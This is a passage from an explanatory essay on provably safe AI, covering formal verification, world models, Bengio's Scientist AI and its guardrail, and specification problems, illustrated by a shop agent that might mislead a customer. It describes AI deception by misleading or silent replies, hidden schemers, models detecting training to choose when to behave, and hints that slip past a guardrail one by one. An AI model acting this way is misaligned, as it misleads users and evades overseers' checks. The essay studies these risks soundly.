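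Checking a whole set of possible Anas doesn't remove the difficulty. If the set includes a customer who takes any message from the shop to mean the parcel has left, A rejects every message. If the shop leaves that customer out, the proof doesn't cover people like her.

### Is the world too complicated for a proof?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has symbols that match the physical world closely enough. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The check ruled out certain bugs, but didn't cover a faulty transistor or the landing itself. According to one analysis the essay cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

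According to the essay, misinformation is even harder to model than biology. A chatbot's answer could end up in a speech or on social media, so the world model's builders don't know whose minds to include. They would also have to decide whether a genuine photograph shown out of context counts as misinformation.

One commenter replied that the essay disputes bigger claims than Dalrymple and colleagues make. For example, they propose DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, a guarantee that doesn't require simulating a human body. The shop's problem is similarly narrow, since the shop knows who will read the message and which fact she is asking about, but it still has to model how she reads.

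Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies of their own to the charge that the world is too complicated. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a proof about $n$ steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

A guarantee can weaken quickly as the number of messages grows. If the model of customers is wrong about one message in a thousand, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 90% for 100 messages and 37% for 1,000.

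They also argue that an AI system can carry out a complicated, dangerous plan only if the world is predictable enough to plan in, so an accurate world model must be possible too. This argument is only partly convincing for deception. An AI that plans a long fraud does need to predict its victims, but that ability may be stored in unreadable numbers that no verifier can use. And a model that has only learned that the label message prevents cancellations can mislead Ana without predicting what she will believe.

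Their last reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that people can challenge them. That seems right, and it is useful for auditing. An auditor who sees the shop's figure of 60% for the label message can ask where it came from, or survey some customers to check it.

### An AI that predicts but doesn't want anything

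Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes a more radical approach of building an AI with no goals, so that it has no reason to deceive anyone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this design Scientist AI. Its world model produces theories that explain the available observations, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio co-leads, is developing the idea.

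Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how such a system should learn from human text without picking up human dishonesty:

1. A program relabels the training data. Direct measurements and proved theorems go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that somebody said something, such as "The clerk wrote that parcel 17 had shipped."
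2. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might explain each record. One of them must be that the claim is true.
3. The Predictor, a neural network, estimates the probability of each statement. It does better in training if these estimates explain the records well.
4. Users can then ask whether the parcel has shipped, rather than what a clerk would say about it.

Suppose half of all parcels have left by noon. The clerk writes "shipped" for 95% of those that have left, but also for 30% of those that haven't, because he sometimes goes by the label. After reading his note, an ideal Predictor would put the chance that parcel 17 has left at

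$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.30} = 0.76$$

If the gate scanner misses only 2% of departures and has no record of this parcel, the chance that the parcel shipped falls to about 6%, but a language model that imitated the clerk would still write "shipped".

The training also has to ignore what the answers lead to. If a false answer kept Ana's order, the training would not reward the Predictor for that success. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. Developers do the opposite with ordinary chatbots, rewarding them for answers that people like. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* attributes flattery and unintended goals to this practice.

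Bengio and colleagues admit that their method doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the network might hold beliefs it can't express in words. But they argue that a hidden schemer inside the network would be either easy to notice or very unlikely to arise, because its aims would have to show up in the Explainer's statements or it would have to get many safety questions wrong in a coordinated way.

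### How unlikely is a dangerous Predictor?

The main theorem puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

All the Predictors that random initial settings could give can be grouped by how well they score on the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and $C$ is the most that training could multiply that share. The proof takes a few lines if $C$ is assumed to be finite, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice.

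They illustrate why $R$ might be tiny with a chatbot that harms 100 users. For this to happen, the Predictor would have to misjudge 100 messages to each user. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They stress that this is only an illustration. Errors might well not be independent, since one mistaken idea about vulnerable people could affect every judgement.

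The argument is deliberately limited to harms that require more than one mistake. By the same reasoning, 1% of Predictors would make the one error needed to misinform Ana about her parcel, although in a system with no goals this would be a mistake rather than a lie.

Deception could more easily come from the program that uses the Predictor. The shop might write a program that uses the Predictor to estimate how likely Ana is to keep her order after each possible reply, then sends the reply with the highest probability. The Predictor would honestly report that the label message works best, and the program would send it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that users could build such an agent, deliberately or by accident.

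Such an agent would be unusually easy to audit if the Predictor is as honest as its designers hope. The auditor can read the program's aim in its code and use the same Predictor to estimate what Ana will believe after each reply. That estimate won't be certain, because the data contain only what people say and do. Bengio and colleagues therefore class people's beliefs as unobservable, and their argument that the Predictor will be accurate about them relies on assumptions about how well it understands language.

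To stop harmful outputs, they add a guardrail that compares giving an answer with withholding it. For a harmful event $H$, it calculates

$$\Delta = \max\big(0,\ \text{logit}\,P(H \mid \text{answer}) - \text{logit}\,P(H \mid \text{no answer})\big)$$

where $\text{logit}\,p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and blocks the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a set threshold. If $H$ is the event that Ana is misled, the earlier predictions give 2.6 for "Your parcel has shipped", 0.8 for the label message and 0 for the honest reply. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore block the first two.

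But this is specification B in another form, so it can't catch deception by silence. Bengio and colleagues say it assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, and that other cases need separate analysis. A series of hints could also get through. Five messages that each added 0.4 would all pass, but together they could raise the chance that Ana is misled from 40% to 83%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a budget for the total risk.

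The paper leaves the choice of $H$ to the designers. According to the paper, a definition of harm that could withstand a powerful AI's search for loopholes would arguably solve the whole alignment problem.

LawZero has published little evidence from working systems. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the relabelling program but not a finished method, and they have yet to test their main assumptions. In a separate experiment listed on LawZero's research page, existing language models could detect when someone had disturbed their internal activity. The researchers suggest that models might use such signals to tell when they are in training, which would help a dishonest model choose when to behave.

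### World models written as programs

Language models can now write world models as ordinary computer code, which might give a verifier something better than a black-box simulator. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such programs to be fairly readable, because the language models learned from code that people wrote, but think making them accurate will be hard.

WorldCoder (2024), by Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, is an early example. The agent writes a Python program to predict what each action will do, then acts and corrects the program when a prediction fails. It learned simple grid puzzles and simulated household tasks from far less experience than standard reinforcement learning needs. However, WorldCoder assumed that an action in a given situation always has the same result.

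PoE-World (2025), by Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues, dropped that assumption. It combines many small programs, each of which predicts one thing, such as how a ball bounces:

$$P(\text{next state} \mid \text{now}) \;\propto\; \prod_i p_i(\text{next state} \mid \text{now})^{w_i}$$

The weights $w_i$ determine how much each program counts. The method learned models of the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from a few observations, and these models were good enough to plan with, including on new levels. An auditor could read or remove one of the small programs without changing the rest.

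In these games, the system received a list of named objects instead of raw pixels, so it didn't have to learn what a ball looks like. A warehouse camera supplies no such list, and a network that produced one could mix up "labelled" and "shipped". Finding the right rules can also be hard. Zheng (2026), in *NewtonBench*, asked language-model agents to discover the laws of simulated worlds and found that they struggled in complex ones. Giving the more capable models a tool for running code could make them worse, because they stopped exploring too early and settled for a poor answer. Newer models may do better.

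Language is a harder subject than Pong. A program that predicts Ana's beliefs might begin like this:

```
def chance_ana_thinks_it_left(message):
    if "shipped" in message: return 0.90
    if "label" in message:   return 0.60
    return 0.40
```

An auditor can see that the program predicts the label message will mislead most customers. The auditor may also notice that the program wrongly predicts that the honest message "Your parcel has not shipped" will mislead 90% of them, because it contains the word "shipped". A programmer can fix that, but customers understand far too many phrases for anyone to write a rule for each. Sooner or later, a programmer would replace the program's last line with a call to a language model. An auditor could still read the rest of the program, but the predictions that matter would come from the language model, which the auditor can't read.

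### What would it cost in ability?

Dalrymple and colleagues expect most of the work to come at the start. Once researchers have good specifications and fast verifiers, checking another system should take little extra work, whereas thorough testing has to be repeated for each new system. Their design also lets developers keep their most capable models and check only what those models produce.

They are also optimistic because a world model can be simpler than a skilled way of acting in the world. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a strategy for winning. But for the shop, the rule "Tell customers what the record shows" takes three lines of Jason code, while a model of how customers understand messages would be an enormous project. Requiring a proof that nobody is misled could therefore make a simple, honest agent take much more work to build.

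LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that Scientist AI involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because in its theory a dishonest answer is also inaccurate. Scientist AI might still perform worse than its rivals. The accuracy argument assumes enough data and computing power, and the long-term plan is to train the Predictor from scratch, because an existing language model would carry over its tendency to imitate humans. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. A company would therefore have to pay for two leading systems, and the guardrail would block some harmless answers to customers.

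The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but argues that building such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI* would address this by making it illegal to build human-level AI without quantitative safety limits, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. The technical example in that talk is only a small network that adds numbers. Researchers translated it into Python code and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, but no such translation exists for a network that talks to customers.

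### When proofs become cheap

Writing proofs used to be one of the most laborious steps, but that is changing fast. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Nobody has to trust the agents, because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, a proof checker can consist of a few hundred lines of human-written code and will reject a faulty proof wherever it came from.

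Faster provers should help the shop's Jason agent. They could make it practical to check each newly learned plan before the agent uses it, and to verify agents with too many states for a model checker to search.

Fermat's theorem, though, fits on one line, and mathematicians had agreed for centuries on what it meant. For the shop, "not misled" has at least three possible definitions, which differ on whether the agent may stay silent. Ammann expects that as proofs get easier, the need for trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to check carefully. The experiments at MIT Lincoln Laboratory suggest that people will often make mistakes in this checking.

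Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI here too, to propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two of them conflict. Such a tool could show the shop's manager the case of the silent agent, and the manager could decide whether its behaviour is acceptable. But the manager, who profits when customers don't cancel, may not be the right person to decide. Ammann's plan includes research on how the people affected by a system could take part in such decisions.

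Powerful provers may even make a loose specification more dangerous. An AI that must produce both an agent and a proof can satisfy specification B with an agent that never replies. The proof would be correct, and the certificate would look the same as one for an honest agent.

Chechik, Kang and colleagues write in *Specification Engineering* that little is understood about what makes a specification correct. At a seminar they organised in 2025, specialists found they didn't agree on what a specification is. In one study presented there, people and AI agents worked on the design of search-and-rescue drones. The agents wrote specifications with perfect grammar, but they settled details too early and let the meanings of terms change. The presenter called the results "specifictions". Today's models are better and may make fewer of these mistakes, but somebody would still need to tell them whether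 a shop that says nothing to Ana has misled her.
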